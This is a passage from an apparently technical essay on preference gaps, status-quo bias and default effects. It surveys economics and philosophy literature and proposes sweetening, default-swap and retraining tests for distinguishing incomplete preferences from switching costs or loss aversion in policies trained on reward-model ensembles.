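Masatlioglu and Ok show that loss aversion, often treated as the cause of status-quo bias, can have the opposite effect. In their example, an agent values gaining a mug at 1, losing one at −2, and gaining $t$ dollars at $t^{0.8}$, so each extra dollar adds less. Starting with nothing, it prefers a mug and \$100, worth about 40.81, to \$103 and no mug, worth about 40.76. Once it owns the mug and the \$100, however, it will swap them for the \$103. It loses 2 by giving up the mug but gains about 2.4 from the extra \$3, which added only about 0.95 on top of \$100 when it started with nothing.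 The agent therefore leaves a default that it would have chosen if there had been no default. This cannot happen if gains and losses count in strict proportion to their size, as they do in both examples with score points above.

The endowment effect, in which people demand more money to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, doesn't identify loss aversion either. Tversky and Kahneman's model always produces this effect, while Masatlioglu and Ok give cases of status-quo bias without it. But *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) derives the effect for people who are unsure how to trade one good against another and act cautiously, even if they treat gains and losses alike. An observer therefore learns little about the cause from finding that a policy requires a larger bonus to leave an option than it would give up to get it.

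Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argues that inertia can explain a refusal to switch without loss aversion. A person needs a motive to act, and she has none if switching would leave her equally well off, so she stays where she is. This explains why most students Gal asked would keep a quarter rather than swap it for one from a different mint. Loss aversion doesn't explain their choice, because people don't normally feel that they lose anything by swapping identical things. Gal told the students to assume that the swap took insignificant time and effort, but when two coins are equally good, even a tiny amount of remaining time or effort would be enough to tip the choice.

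Such inertia would rarely matter if people knew exactly what things were worth to them, since they would hardly ever value two different things equally. Gal's answer is that preferences are fuzzy. Someone might have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about \$3 to about \$7. She might also have none between \$5 and a plain mug, or between \$5 and a mug with a fancy handle, yet strongly prefer the fancy handle to the plain one. Gal calls this fuzzy indifference, but it is a preference gap as defined here, because improving the mug doesn't create a preference for it over the \$5. Gal is therefore describing a gap with inertia. The ends of the fuzzy range, \$3 and \$7, correspond to the thresholds of −5 and 3 in the first example.

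### Gaps that the default settles

Bewley's theory, the oldest formal version of a gap with inertia, assumes incomplete preferences and inertia and works out how a person with both would behave. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, started instead with a separate, complete preference ranking for each default. He assumed that these rankings favour the default and added some standard conditions on choice under uncertainty. He proved that the person must then act as though she held a set of probability estimates and would leave her default only for an option with a higher expected utility under every one of them.

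A preference gap or a status-quo bias can each explain the same refusals. One version of Ortoleva's model also suggests that a default can make a gap look bigger. The person in the model uses a larger set of estimates to decide whether to leave her default and a smaller set for all her other choices, so having a default makes her act as though she were less sure. If a trained policy behaved the same way, a developer who measured its gaps only by its refusals would overestimate them.

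Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, gives a reason to prefer preference gaps as an explanation. Behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with what she owns, which in effect treats her as a different person each time. They then can't judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off, or test many claims about her preferences. If her preferences are incomplete, they can stay fixed while her behaviour depends on the default. Keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, and there is no reason to expect her to stop doing so over time. This argument concerns which theory is more useful to economists and doesn't show that any particular agent has gaps. A training penalty can make a policy keep its default whether or not doing so serves the policy's goals.

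In the *Introduction* to a 2025 book, Mandler adds that people who choose arbitrarily between options they can't compare risk undermining the goals they are sure of. An agent with B+ might trade it for A, since it has no preference between them, and then trade A for B for the same reason, even though every member scores B lower than B+. Keeping the default is the most obvious protection, and on this view status-quo bias is a sensible response to preference gaps rather than a separate fault.

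Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, uses one incomplete ranking to explain both why people keep a default and why they refuse to choose at all. Someone who already has insurance policy A can keep it or switch to B or C. Someone with no insurance who can't decide between A, B and C may put off the decision, even though she would buy any of them if it were the only one on offer. Gerasimou calls the common principle partial dominance. A person without a default picks an option only if she prefers it to at least one other option and prefers nothing else on offer to it. A person with a default leaves it only for an option she prefers to the default, and only if she prefers nothing else on offer to that option.

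Gerasimou's agent and Masatlioglu and Ok's agent both keep A when offered B+, and both swap B for B+. Without a default they can differ from each other and from an agent that follows maximality:

| Options, with no default | Highest total | Partial dominance | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | either | neither | either |
| A, B and B+ | B+ | B+ | A or B+ |

With only A and B on offer, the totals are equal and Gerasimou's agent doesn't choose. When B+ is added, the agent chooses it because it prefers B+ to B, although it still has no preference between B+ and A. An earlier version of the paper, *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012), also considers a person who can't put off the choice. If she can't rank any of the options, she may pick any of them. A policy that must always output something resembles this person more than someone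 who can put off the choice.

The two theories also differ in how strong a status-quo bias they allow. In Gerasimou's model, a person who would always pick x over y with no default also switches from y to x when y is her default. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, she may stay with y. A preference gap with inertia therefore can't fully explain why an agent keeps a default it would otherwise reliably reject. Something else, such as a switching cost, must be involved.

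### Why more refusals do not settle it

Petersen argues that a few choices are rarely enough to identify a preference. If someone picks A when B is also available, she may prefer A, be indifferent, or be unable to compare them. If the outcomes are uncertain, her choice also depends on how likely she thinks each outcome is, so a single choice is evidence about both her preferences and her beliefs. An observer who concludes that she prefers A will expect her to pick it again, but she may well pick B next time.

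*Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) proves that an agent's one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from a preference gap, but sequences of trades can. An agent that trades only between options it is indifferent between never ends up with something worse. An agent that trades between options it can't rank may, for example by trading B+ for A and then A for B, which is worse than B+.

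Nor does a gap always produce refusals. Wentworth takes a missing preference to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other. Thornley and Petersen take it to mean that the agent may choose either one, perhaps at random, so the veto rule is only one of the rules that an agent with gaps could follow. Mandler's *Introduction* mentions another, which is to take the safest course by making the worst outcome as good as possible. Applied to the members' scores, this is the lowest-score rule, under which the agent would swap A for B+ even though it has no preference between them. An observer would see a willing trade and might wrongly conclude that there was no gap. (Whether the members would trade with each other until no gaps remained is a separate dispute.)

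A policy's competence is not enough to rule out either gap hypothesis, or to show that its refusals come from a switching cost or loss aversion. The argument for ruling out both gap hypotheses is that a capable agent must have complete preferences, or else it will follow plans that are worse than others it could have followed. People cite theorems for this claim, but Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* finds that none of them states that an agent must act as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid such plans. Petersen's proof about agents that look ahead also counts against the claim.

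## Tests that make one option slightly better

A developer who knows only that a policy refuses to trade A for B can still measure how much better B has to become before the policy takes it. The sweetening test does this for any pair of options that the policy will not trade in either direction:

1. Make several versions of B, each better or worse than the original by a measured amount, and record every ensemble member's score for each version.
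2. Start the policy with A as its default, offer it each version of B many times, and count how often it switches.
3. Start it with each version of B instead, offer it A, and count again.
4. Plot the probability that the policy ends up with B against the bonus, with one curve for each starting option.

If the policy is indifferent between A and B and the default has no effect, both curves jump from 0 to 1 at a bonus of zero. Under the veto rule, they jump at different bonuses. In the earlier example, where member 1 scores B three points below A and member 2 scores it five points above, the curve for an agent that starts with A jumps at a bonus of 3, and the curve for one that starts with B jumps at −5. Both curves are flat between those two values.

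A flat region this wide rules out ordinary indifference but not a switching penalty, because the earlier agent that loses 4 points for any switch has the same two curves. The closest published experiment offered unequal coins to agents trained without an ensemble, so the results below are predictions.

### Improving the option the policy already has

To separate the two explanations, the developer can offer the policy its current option, A, with a bonus of 1 point. Both members score the improved A higher than A, so the veto agent accepts. The agent with the switching cost would gain 1 point and lose 4 by switching, so it refuses.

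The bonus has to be smaller than the suspected cost, which is half the width of the flat region. Trying a range of bonuses is better still, because the smallest one the policy accepts measures the cost directly. A policy may have both a preference gap and a switching cost. Suppose it moves only if every member gains more than 1 point, and its flat region between A and B runs from −6 to 4. It then refuses improvements of 1 point or less to its own option. Subtracting twice the cost from the region's width of 10 points leaves 8, the part that comes from the members' disagreement.

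The improved option must also take as much effort to get as B does. If the policy has to walk to another room for B, the improved A should be in that room too. Otherwise the policy might accept the improvement only because it takes no effort to collect.

This control also shows whether the policy can detect the bonus. A policy that can't distinguish a slightly better answer from the original will have a flat region whatever its preferences are, but it will also fail to take the better version of its own option.

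Two other kinds of agent pass the control. The first is the agent described earlier, whose switching cost for each move equals the average gain minus the lowest gain. It always makes the same choices as the veto agent, so no sweetening test can separate them. The second weighs losses more heavily than gains. It loses nothing by taking a better version of what it has, so it accepts the swap no matter how heavily it weighs losses.

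### Matching the width to the members' disagreement

Testers can detect loss weighting from the width of the flat region. In the two-member example, an agent that counts losses double has a flat region from −2.33 to 0.33, a width of 2.67 points, compared with 8 under unanimity.

In experiments on people, nobody knows how wide the region ought to be. Here the developer has the members' scores and can compute the width for every pair in advance. With $L$ (negative) and $H$ (positive) again standing for the members' lowest and highest score differences, the predicted widths are

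- $H - L$ for the veto rule,
- $2c$ for a constant switching cost $c$, and
- $\frac{\lambda - 1}{\lambda + 1}(H - L)$ for two members when losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains.

A single pair is not enough, because a suitable switching cost can match the veto rule on any one pair. The predictions separate when the developer tests pairs on which the members disagree by different amounts:

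| Members' differences | Veto rule | Switching cost of 4 | Losses counted double |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| −3 and 5 | 8 | 8 | 2.67 |
| −6 and 9 | 15 | 8 | 5 |

The developer can then fit a line through the observed widths:

$$\text{observed width} = a + b\,(H - L)$$

The veto rule predicts $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A constant switching cost of 4 predicts $a = 8$ and $b = 0$. Counting losses twice as much as gains predicts $a = 0$ and $b = 1/3$. The slope $b$ rises to 0.8 if losses count nine times as much as gains and to 0.98 if they count 99 times as much. A slope of 0.98 would be hard to distinguish from 1 in real data, but an agent with that slope behaves almost exactly like the veto agent anyway.

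A slope of 1 is still not conclusive. An agent that counts losses double would also produce it if it treated the differences between options as three times as large as the members' scores imply. The developer can check for this by using an ensemble of three or more members and choosing pairs of options on which the most extreme members are the same distance apart but the other members' preferences vary. Suppose the extremes are again −3 and 5. The veto agent's flat region runs from −5 to 3 whatever the third member prefers. For an agent that counts losses double, it runs from −2 to 0 if the third member favours B by 1 point, and from −1 to 1.4 if that member favours A by 3. If this agent also magnifies the differences, its flat region changes but still depends on the third member.

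Masatlioglu and Ok's agent passes every test of this kind even though it has a complete ranking, because it behaves like the veto agent whenever it has a default. To find the complete ranking, the developer has to change or remove the default.

### Uneven bonuses, noise and the training penalty

The predictions above assume that a bonus adds the same amount to every member's score, but a real improvement may not. Suppose a developer improves answer B by adding detail, which member 2 rewards and member 1 ignores. Member 1 still scores B three points below A however much detail is added, so the veto agent never switches from A to B, and the flat region seems unlimited.

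An uneven bonus can also spoil the control. If only one member values the improvement to the current option, unanimity ranks the improved version higher, but the lowest gain is zero. A policy trained to maximise the lowest gain then scores no higher by accepting it. The developer can avoid both mistakes by predicting each switch from the members' scores for each version instead of from the amount of detail added.

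*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) extends the philosophers' use of small improvements to small worsenings and to neutral changes, which leave an option exactly as good as before. A developer could also test neutral changes by rewriting B in ways that leave every member's score the same. If the policy switches for one wording and not for another, it is responding to something other than the scores, and its response to a real bonus may partly reflect the wording too.

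If a policy chooses randomly, flat regions are hard to establish by counting its choices. A policy that would switch 14% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of refusing 20 offers in a row. For a policy that would switch 1% of the time, the chance falls that low only after about 300 refusals in a row. But the developer can often read the probability of each action directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated trials.

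This matters most for a policy held in place by the training penalty for leaving the initial policy. In the earlier example, the initial policy favoured X over Y by 99 to 1 and $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, was 0.05. If the reward model otherwise scores X and Y equally, a bonus of 0.01 raises the probability of choosing Y from 1% to about 1.2%. Detecting such a small rise reliably would take tens of thousands of trials at each bonus, and with fewer the curve would look flat. The logarithm of the odds makes the pattern easier to see:

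$$\log\frac{\pi^*(Y)}{\pi^*(X)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(Y)}{\pi_0(X)} = \frac{r(Y) - r(X)}{\beta}$$

The left-hand side rises linearly with the bonus, with a slope of $1/\beta$, or 20 per point here. Under the veto rule, it stays flat up to the threshold and then jumps. The $\pi_0$ term corrects for any preference the initial policy already had for the sweetened version, which would otherwise look like an effect of training. A policy trained with both a floor under every member and a penalty would probably show a flat stretch followed by a gradual rise.

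### Gambles

The test works best when each option has a certain outcome, because a policy with a genuine preference gap may trade readily when outcomes are uncertain. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine a problem known as opaque sweetening. Take options A and B with scores of (0, 5) and (5, 0), and let A+ and B+ add 1 to both scores. A fair coin decides what each gamble pays:

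| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (0, 5) | B (5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Sweetened | B+ (6, 1) | A+ (1, 6) | (3.5, 3.5) |

Suppose the policy has the plain gamble and can swap it for the sweetened one. If it applies the veto rule to average scores, it accepts, because both members' averages rise by 1. If it applies the rule to heads and tails separately, it refuses, because the swap lowers member 2's score by four points on heads and member 1's by four points on tails. The training rules described earlier mostly use average scores and so favour acceptance, but a policy might learn to compare outcomes one at a time.

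Francis and Gustafsson argue that a rational agent must prefer the sweetened gamble, because it offers the same chances of better outcomes. Their opponents reply that an agent may lack this preference if it knows that, however the coin lands, it will not prefer what the sweetened gamble pays. One defence is that the agent may defer to its fully informed self, who would have no preference either way. But deferring does not work in general. For example, one gamble might pay A+ on heads and A on tails, while another pays A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows that it will prefer one payout to the other once the coin has landed, yet it should clearly be indifferent between the gambles beforehand.

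Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument adds a third gamble, which pays B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than this one however the coin lands, so anyone who is indifferent between the third gamble and the plain one must prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one. The argument depends on whether an agent that can't compare A with B should still be indifferent to which side of the coin pays which. Francis and Gustafsson argue that it should. Suppose A is an apple, B an orange and C poison. Nobody minds which side of the coin pays the apple and which the poison, or which pays the orange and which the poison. If preferences are transitive and an agent can ignore any case in which two gambles pay the same, then the agent should not mind which side pays the apple and which the orange.

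*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives an example in which the policy may leave a guaranteed default without any sweetening. A consumer won't give up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin flip between these trades gains her one apple and one orange on average. If her preferences follow a set of utility functions that value gambles at their averages, she prefers the coin flip to what she has, although she prefers neither of its outcomes. Lederman finds this implausible because the consumer will get only one of the outcomes, and develops a theory that rules out such preferences by giving up independence, a standard axiom of decision theory.

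Francis and Gustafsson defend such preferences with a choice between two job offers. One pays \$160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin flip between \$100,000 with 55 days and \$200,000 with 5 days, which averages \$150,000 and 30 days. Someone may reasonably prefer the certain package because it beats the average on both pay and holiday, even if she can't rank it against either possible result of the coin flip.

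So a policy that accepts one of these gambles may still have a preference gap. A refusal is also ambiguous, because an agent that counts losses double and compares outcomes one at a time refuses the sweetened gamble too. Whichever way the coin lands, that agent gains 6 and loses 4, and it counts the loss as 8.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have long used a thought experiment much like the sweetening test to argue that some options cannot be ranked. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) compares a career as a lawyer with one as a philosopher, where neither seems better. Adding \$1,000 to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have made the legal career better. So neither is better, and they are not equally good. Many philosophers conclude that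 the careers are incomparable, while Chang argues that some options of this kind are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par."

The simplest objection is that one career is better and you don't know which. Chang replies that such ignorance is implausible when you compare the taste of coffee with that of tea, because you are the authority on which tastes better to you. In a more general argument, she imagines raising the lawyer's salary a dollar at a time, from a level at which law is clearly worse to one at which it is clearly better. If a single dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary at which neither is better. The careers can't be equally good there, because law would then be worse with fifty cents less and better with fifty cents more, a difference of only a dollar.

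A policy's ignorance is less of a problem for a test based on choices. Even if the policy is unsure about B, each point of bonus raises its best estimate of B's value by a point. If it acts on that estimate and has no bias toward its default, its two curves jump at the same bonus. Without such a bias, an unsure policy would produce a flat region only if it also used some form of caution, such as Bewley's rule of leaving the default only for an option that looks better under every estimate.

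A harder objection is that the word "better" is vague. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, describes an arrangement much like the sweetening test. He varies the income from a secure career and compares each version with one fixed, adventurous career. At high incomes the secure career is better, at low incomes the adventurous one is, and in between there may be a zone with no clear answer. Broome argues that this zone can't have blurred edges if neither career is better anywhere inside it. At a blurred upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better but not false that the secure one is. Broome thinks that any such asymmetry already makes the secure career better, which he calls the collapsing principle, so the edge would be sharp. The alternative is that the whole zone is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that the secure career is better, and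 likewise for the adventurous one.

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds Broome's collapsing principle dubious. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, offers a model that allows both vague comparisons and options that really are unranked. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without relying on the collapsing principle. Chang replies that an arbitrary decision can settle a vague case but not a hard comparison. Two people who classify a borderline bald man differently have no real disagreement, but two people who differ over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo do, and flipping a coin would not settle it.

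Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, points out that the argument does not distinguish options that can't be compared from options whose comparison is vague. The sweetening test has the same limit. On one common theory, a vague statement is true only if it is true under every reasonable way of making it precise. If each ensemble member represents one way of making "better" precise, "B is better than A" is true only when every member scores B higher. This is almost the unanimity ranking, so vagueness and a preference gap can produce the same flat region. In theory, the region's edges are sharp because the members' scores are exact numbers. If the observed edges are blurred, noise or the training penalty is a more likely cause than vagueness.

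A series of choices may distinguish vagueness from a preference gap. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang imagines someone who arbitrarily decides that interior design is a better career than banking, and then that banking without a year-end bonus is better than interior design. She ends up with a worse career than the banking job she turned down. Most theories of vagueness forbid this pair of decisions because no single precise meaning of "better" makes both correct, but a preference gap alone doesn't forbid it.

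The last objection is to the small-improvement argument's assumption that if B+ is better than B, and B is exactly as good as A, then B+ is better than A. Raleigh shows in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone who is surer that preferences are complete than that this rule holds can reject the rule instead. She can say that the agent is indifferent between A and B and between A and B+, even though it prefers B+ to B. Raleigh cites a study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people would break the rule in such cases. Van Hees and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only this pattern can always explain it by a complete ranking without cycles.

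Such an agent is not indifferent in the sense used so far, so the dispute is partly about what "indifferent" means. But a policy would mislead a developer if it broke the rule by having a complete set of scores and ignoring every difference smaller than 4 points. It would have a flat region 8 points wide for every pair, however much the members disagreed, and would turn down a 1-point improvement to the option it already had.

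## Tests that change or remove the default

The sweetening test assumes that the developer can choose which option is the policy's default. For a trained policy, "default" can mean at least three things. Take an agent that buys a factory's parts from supplier A or supplier B:

- The do-nothing option is what happens if the agent takes no action. If the contract with A renews automatically, this is A.
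- The labelled option is the one that the prompt or the environment presents as current or preselected. If the prompt calls A "our current supplier", this is A.
- The initial favourite is the option that the policy usually chose before this training began.

The three often coincide, so a refusal to leave A doesn't show which of them keeps the policy there. Research on people has the same problem. Dean (2008), in *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, notes that "status quo" has meant the option a person chose before, the one she owns, the one she gets by default, or the one she expects. In 1992, Ritov and Baron tried to separate a preference for the current state from a preference for inaction, and found only the second. In 1994, Schweitzer found that both had similar effects. *CogBias* (2026), which measures biases in language models, still puts the two under one heading.

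### Changing one default at a time

The developer can change each kind of default while holding the others fixed:

| Default | Change | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing option | let A's contract lapse, so that B supplies the parts unless the agent acts | the wording of the prompt |
| Labelled option | call B the current supplier | the effort needed to choose each supplier |
| Initial favourite | retrain from an initial policy that usually chooses B | the ensemble, the data and the number of steps |

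Testing every combination of the three changes requires eight conditions but only two training runs, because the developer can make two of the changes to a finished policy.

The possible causes of a refusal bias an agent toward different defaults. An agent that avoids effort will stay with the do-nothing option. The training penalty and the lowest-gain, floor and common-direction rules all tie a policy to its initial favourite. A policy trained by one of these rules could ignore the prompt's labels and still have a strong status-quo bias.

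Suppose the developer has found the default that matters and can move it. In the two-member example, member 1 scores B three points below A and member 2 scores it five points above. With no bonus on either option, the four hypotheses predict:

| Hypothesis | Default A | Default B | No default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | keeps A | keeps B | B |
| Loss aversion | keeps A | keeps B | B |
| Gap with inertia | keeps A | keeps B | A or B |
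| Gap without inertia | A or B | A or B | A or B |

(The loss-averse agent picks B in the last column if it weighs both scores equally when it has nothing to lose.)

A policy that has a preference gap and always keeps its default will follow every swap, choosing whichever option is now the default. So will an agent that prefers B by 1 point but loses 4 points by switching. A swap therefore shows whether the default affects the policy's choice, but not whether the default is overriding a preference. If the policy doesn't follow the swap, either it has no inertia on that pair or the developer moved the wrong default.

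### Choosing without a default

To test whether the agent prefers one supplier regardless of the default, the developer can offer A and B with neither as the default. Neither supplier has a contract, the prompt calls neither one current, choosing either takes one action, and their order is random. Doing nothing must still lead to some outcome, so the developer picks one that every ensemble member scores far below both A and B, such as a factory with no parts. Under Masatlioglu and Ok's conditions, a default this bad doesn't influence the choice.

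The developer then varies the bonus on B as before. The agent with the switching cost now has no default to switch from, so it chooses only by its 1-point preference for B and the bonus. It picks A when the bonus is below −1 and B when it is above. Its flat region, which ran from −5 to 3 when it had a default, shrinks to a single point. A preference gap stays the same width, because the members still disagree between −5 and 3. Their ranking doesn't determine a choice there, so the agent has to choose by a coin flip or habit.

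Noise could blur this difference, but the curves should still have different shapes. Suppose noise makes the agent with complete preferences pick B 27% of the time at a bonus of −5 and 73% of the time at 3. Its probability of picking B rises steadily between those points and passes 50% at −1. If a policy flips a coin whenever the members disagree, its probability stays at 50% between −5 and 3 and jumps at both points.

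A long flat stretch with no default is good evidence of a gap. A single jump is harder to interpret. The curve jumps once at 3 if the policy habitually picks A when the members disagree, or once at −5 if it habitually picks B. These positions match the most extreme members' scores, which would be a strange coincidence if the agent had complete preferences of its own.

A jump at −1 is harder to interpret. Dean describes an agent that takes the best option if its incomplete preferences identify one, and otherwise keeps its default. If it has no acceptable default, it thinks harder and completes its preferences, for example by adding up its scores. Offered A and B with no default, this agent behaves just like the agent with the switching cost, and so does Masatlioglu and Ok's agent. To distinguish either of them from an agent with a constant switching cost, the developer would have to return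 to the sweetening test and improve the option the agent already has.

### Retraining from another start

To remove the initial favourite, the developer has to train the policy again, because a new prompt or environment leaves it in place. One run could start from a policy that chooses A 95% of the time and another from a policy that chooses B 95% of the time, each made by a little extra training on examples. Both starting policies choose each option often enough for training to sample it, so poor exploration would not explain a difference between the final policies. Several runs from each start would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

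If training maximises the members' average score or the lowest average score, with no penalty, both runs should end in the same place. If they end apart, the developer still needs to know whether the cause is the penalty or the members' disagreement. The formula for the penalised optimum helps here. Call the two starting policies $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0'$, and the policies they become $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Training multiplies the odds of B by the same factor in both runs, so the factor cancels:

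$$\log\frac{\pi'(B)}{\pi'(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_0'(B)}{\pi_0'(A)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)}$$

Fully penalised training leaves the log-odds gap between the two policies exactly unchanged, at about 5.9 in this case. This holds for every pair of options, including pairs on which all the members agree.

Without a penalty, the common-direction rule preserves differences between the starting policies only where the members disagree. If every member scores B higher than A by 0.10, the rule takes both runs to B. With a penalty of strength 0.05, the run that started with A chooses B only 28% of the time, while the other run chooses it 99% of the time. The developer can therefore best detect the penalty's effect on pairs where the members agree, then subtract it from the results on pairs where they disagree.

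### Default swaps with people

Since the 1980s, economists have compared choices that have no default with the same choices under different defaults. For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students an unpaid questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In the neutral version of one question, the student inherits money and picks an investment. In the other versions, she inherits a portfolio already in one of the investments and may change it at no significant cost. Each investment was the default in one of these versions, and no student saw two versions of the same question.

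The choice between two college jobs shows why the neutral version matters:

| Version | Chose the East Coast job |
|---|---|
| East Coast job is the default | 80% |
| neutral | 74% |
| West Coast job is the default | 21% |

Without a default, three quarters of the students picked the East Coast job, so most seem to have had a preference that a West Coast default could override. The two swaps alone could suggest instead that students couldn't rank the jobs, since about four in five kept whichever they had. Each version used different students, so the percentages don't show what any one student would have done in all three.

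Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines to the results from all the questions. If a share $n$ of students chose an option in the neutral version, then about $0.17 + 0.83n$ chose it when it was the default, and about $0.83n$ chose it when another option was. These shares would result if 17% of students always kept the default and the rest chose as they would in the neutral version, although a weaker bias spread over more students would fit as well. An option that half the students would choose in the neutral version rises to 59% as the default, and less popular options gain more.

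Another question asked what rent would persuade a firm to change offices, with the new landlord paying for the move. On average, students would pay about 10% extra to move into the newer building but wanted a cut of about 22% to move out of it, both measured as a share of the newer building's rent. This resembles the flat region in the sweetening test. Because the question had no neutral version, the result fits a switching cost, loss aversion or a gap with inertia equally well.

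In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four of the questions with two preregistered samples of 311 and 316 people. They found clear evidence of the bias in three, including the investments and the college jobs, but little sign of it in a choice of car colours. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) turns the same design into a chatbot conversation, with a neutral version and a version for each option that presents it as the status quo. A developer could use that format for a label swap with little change.

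### Does the bias appear only where comparison is hard?

If preference gaps cause inertia, people should keep their default more often when they have trouble comparing it with the alternative. Maltz and Romagnoli tested this in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (2015), an experiment at New York University with 143 students and real money.

The students chose between gambles on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Some bags held 50 chips of each colour. Others held an unknown mix, which the experimenters set at the end of the session from the decimals of a stock index so that nobody could know or influence it. One gamble, which paid \$10 for one colour and \$4 for the other, appeared in 15 comparisons with other gambles. The students first made these choices with no default. Later they received a card saying they owned the \$10/\$4 gamble, and decided each time whether to keep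 it or switch.

Loss aversion predicts status-quo bias in every version, because switching always risks a loss for some colour. Bewley's theory predicts the bias only when at least one bag has an unknown mix. When the odds are known, a person has a single probability estimate, so there are no conflicting estimates to cause the bias.

| Gamble they owned | Alternative | Extra chance of keeping it | Loss aversion | Bewley |
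|---|---|---|---|---|
| known mix | known mix | 4 points, not significant | bias | no bias |
| known mix | unknown mix | 12 points | bias | bias |
| unknown mix | known mix | 10 points | bias | bias |
| unknown mix | unknown mix | 1 point, not significant | bias | bias |

Loss aversion correctly predicts two of the four results, and Bewley's theory predicts three. The test found no clear bias between two known gambles, though it was probably sensitive enough to detect one. Using a standard estimate of loss aversion, Maltz and Romagnoli calculated that each student should have changed about 1.5 answers in favour of the gamble she owned. The actual average was 0.39, which chance could explain.

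But the last row is hard to explain if gaps cause the bias. Maltz and Romagnoli show that, under Ortoleva's version of the theory, a bias in the second row implies one in the last row too, assuming that people had no reason to expect more of one colour. They found no bias in the last row. They suggest, but do not test, that people struggle to compare options of different kinds, so that a known gamble and an unknown one are hard to rank but two unknown ones are not. Masatlioglu and Ok's model fits all four results, but it would also have fitted the opposite results.

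The same reasoning applies to an ensemble, where the developer doesn't have to guess which comparisons are hard. Inertia that comes from the members' disagreement should appear only on pairs about which they disagree. Take two pairs in which B is better than A by 2 points on average:

| Members' differences | Veto rule | Switching cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | chooses B, whichever is the default | keeps the default |
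| −3 and 7 | keeps the default | keeps the default |

We can use the pair on which the members agree to tell the two agents apart, but not to tell the veto rule from loss aversion. The width of the flat region is a better guide for that.

The result for two unknown gambles suggests a further precaution. Members may disagree most about answers that are very different, such as a short blunt reply and a long careful one. If a policy keeps its default only on such pairs, either the disagreement or the difference in kind could be the cause. The developer should include similar answers that divide the members and dissimilar answers that don't. A default effect on the first set but not the second would support the gap explanation much more strongly than the experiment with people does.

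### The number of options

Dean found another cause of default effects, unrelated to preference gaps. Students at New York University chose between lotteries for real money. To set the default, he first offered each student the intended lottery alongside two worth less than half as much. The student nearly always chose the intended lottery, which then appeared as the current selection on the next screen.

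The default hardly mattered when the second screen showed only two lotteries. The first paid \$20 with a 20% chance and \$4 otherwise, and 47% of students chose it when it was the default, compared with 37% when the other lottery was. Dean then added ten lotteries, each plainly worse than one of the original two. Students almost never chose the equivalents of these in simpler tests. With the ten added, 100% chose the first lottery when it was the default, compared with 50% when the other original lottery was.

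Adding options that are clearly worse does not make the best two harder to rank. Dean concludes that people chose the default because the number of options overwhelmed them. A policy might also choose the default when given a long menu, and the developer would mistake this for a preference gap. Testing two options at a time avoids this problem.

Using pairs also avoids a second complication, which is that a default can change how people choose among the other options. When students chose from three options, making the \$20 lottery the default raised the share who picked a still riskier lottery from 15% to 44% and lowered the share who picked the default itself. The veto rule can have a similar effect. An agent whose default scores (0, 4) can move to (1, 5) but not to (10, 0), even if it would take (10, 0) when it has no default. For the same reason, the bad outcome that stands in for "no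 default" has to be worse than both options on every member's score.

### Default effects in language models

Ordinary language models often favor defaults by a wide margin. This matters for a policy trained on an ensemble because training usually starts from such a model.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery. Each agent bought one of two products in each of six categories. In one condition the shop had preselected a product, and each product was the default for half the agents. Agents chose the preselected product about 92% of the time with reasoning turned off and 86% with high reasoning effort. The corresponding figure with no default was about 50%, but because the design was balanced, it would be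 50% even if every agent preferred the same brand of milk. Testing for preference gaps would require each agent's choices between the same two products with no default. The preselected product was both the labelled option and the one an agent got by doing nothing, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, isolated the label more cleanly. Seven models had to name a number from 0 to 30, either how much to take from a shared resource or how much to contribute to a common fund. They had to output a number whether or not they kept the suggested one. Montero-Porras and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model and calculated

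$$\text{net pull} = P(d \mid \text{default } d) - P(d \mid \text{no default})$$

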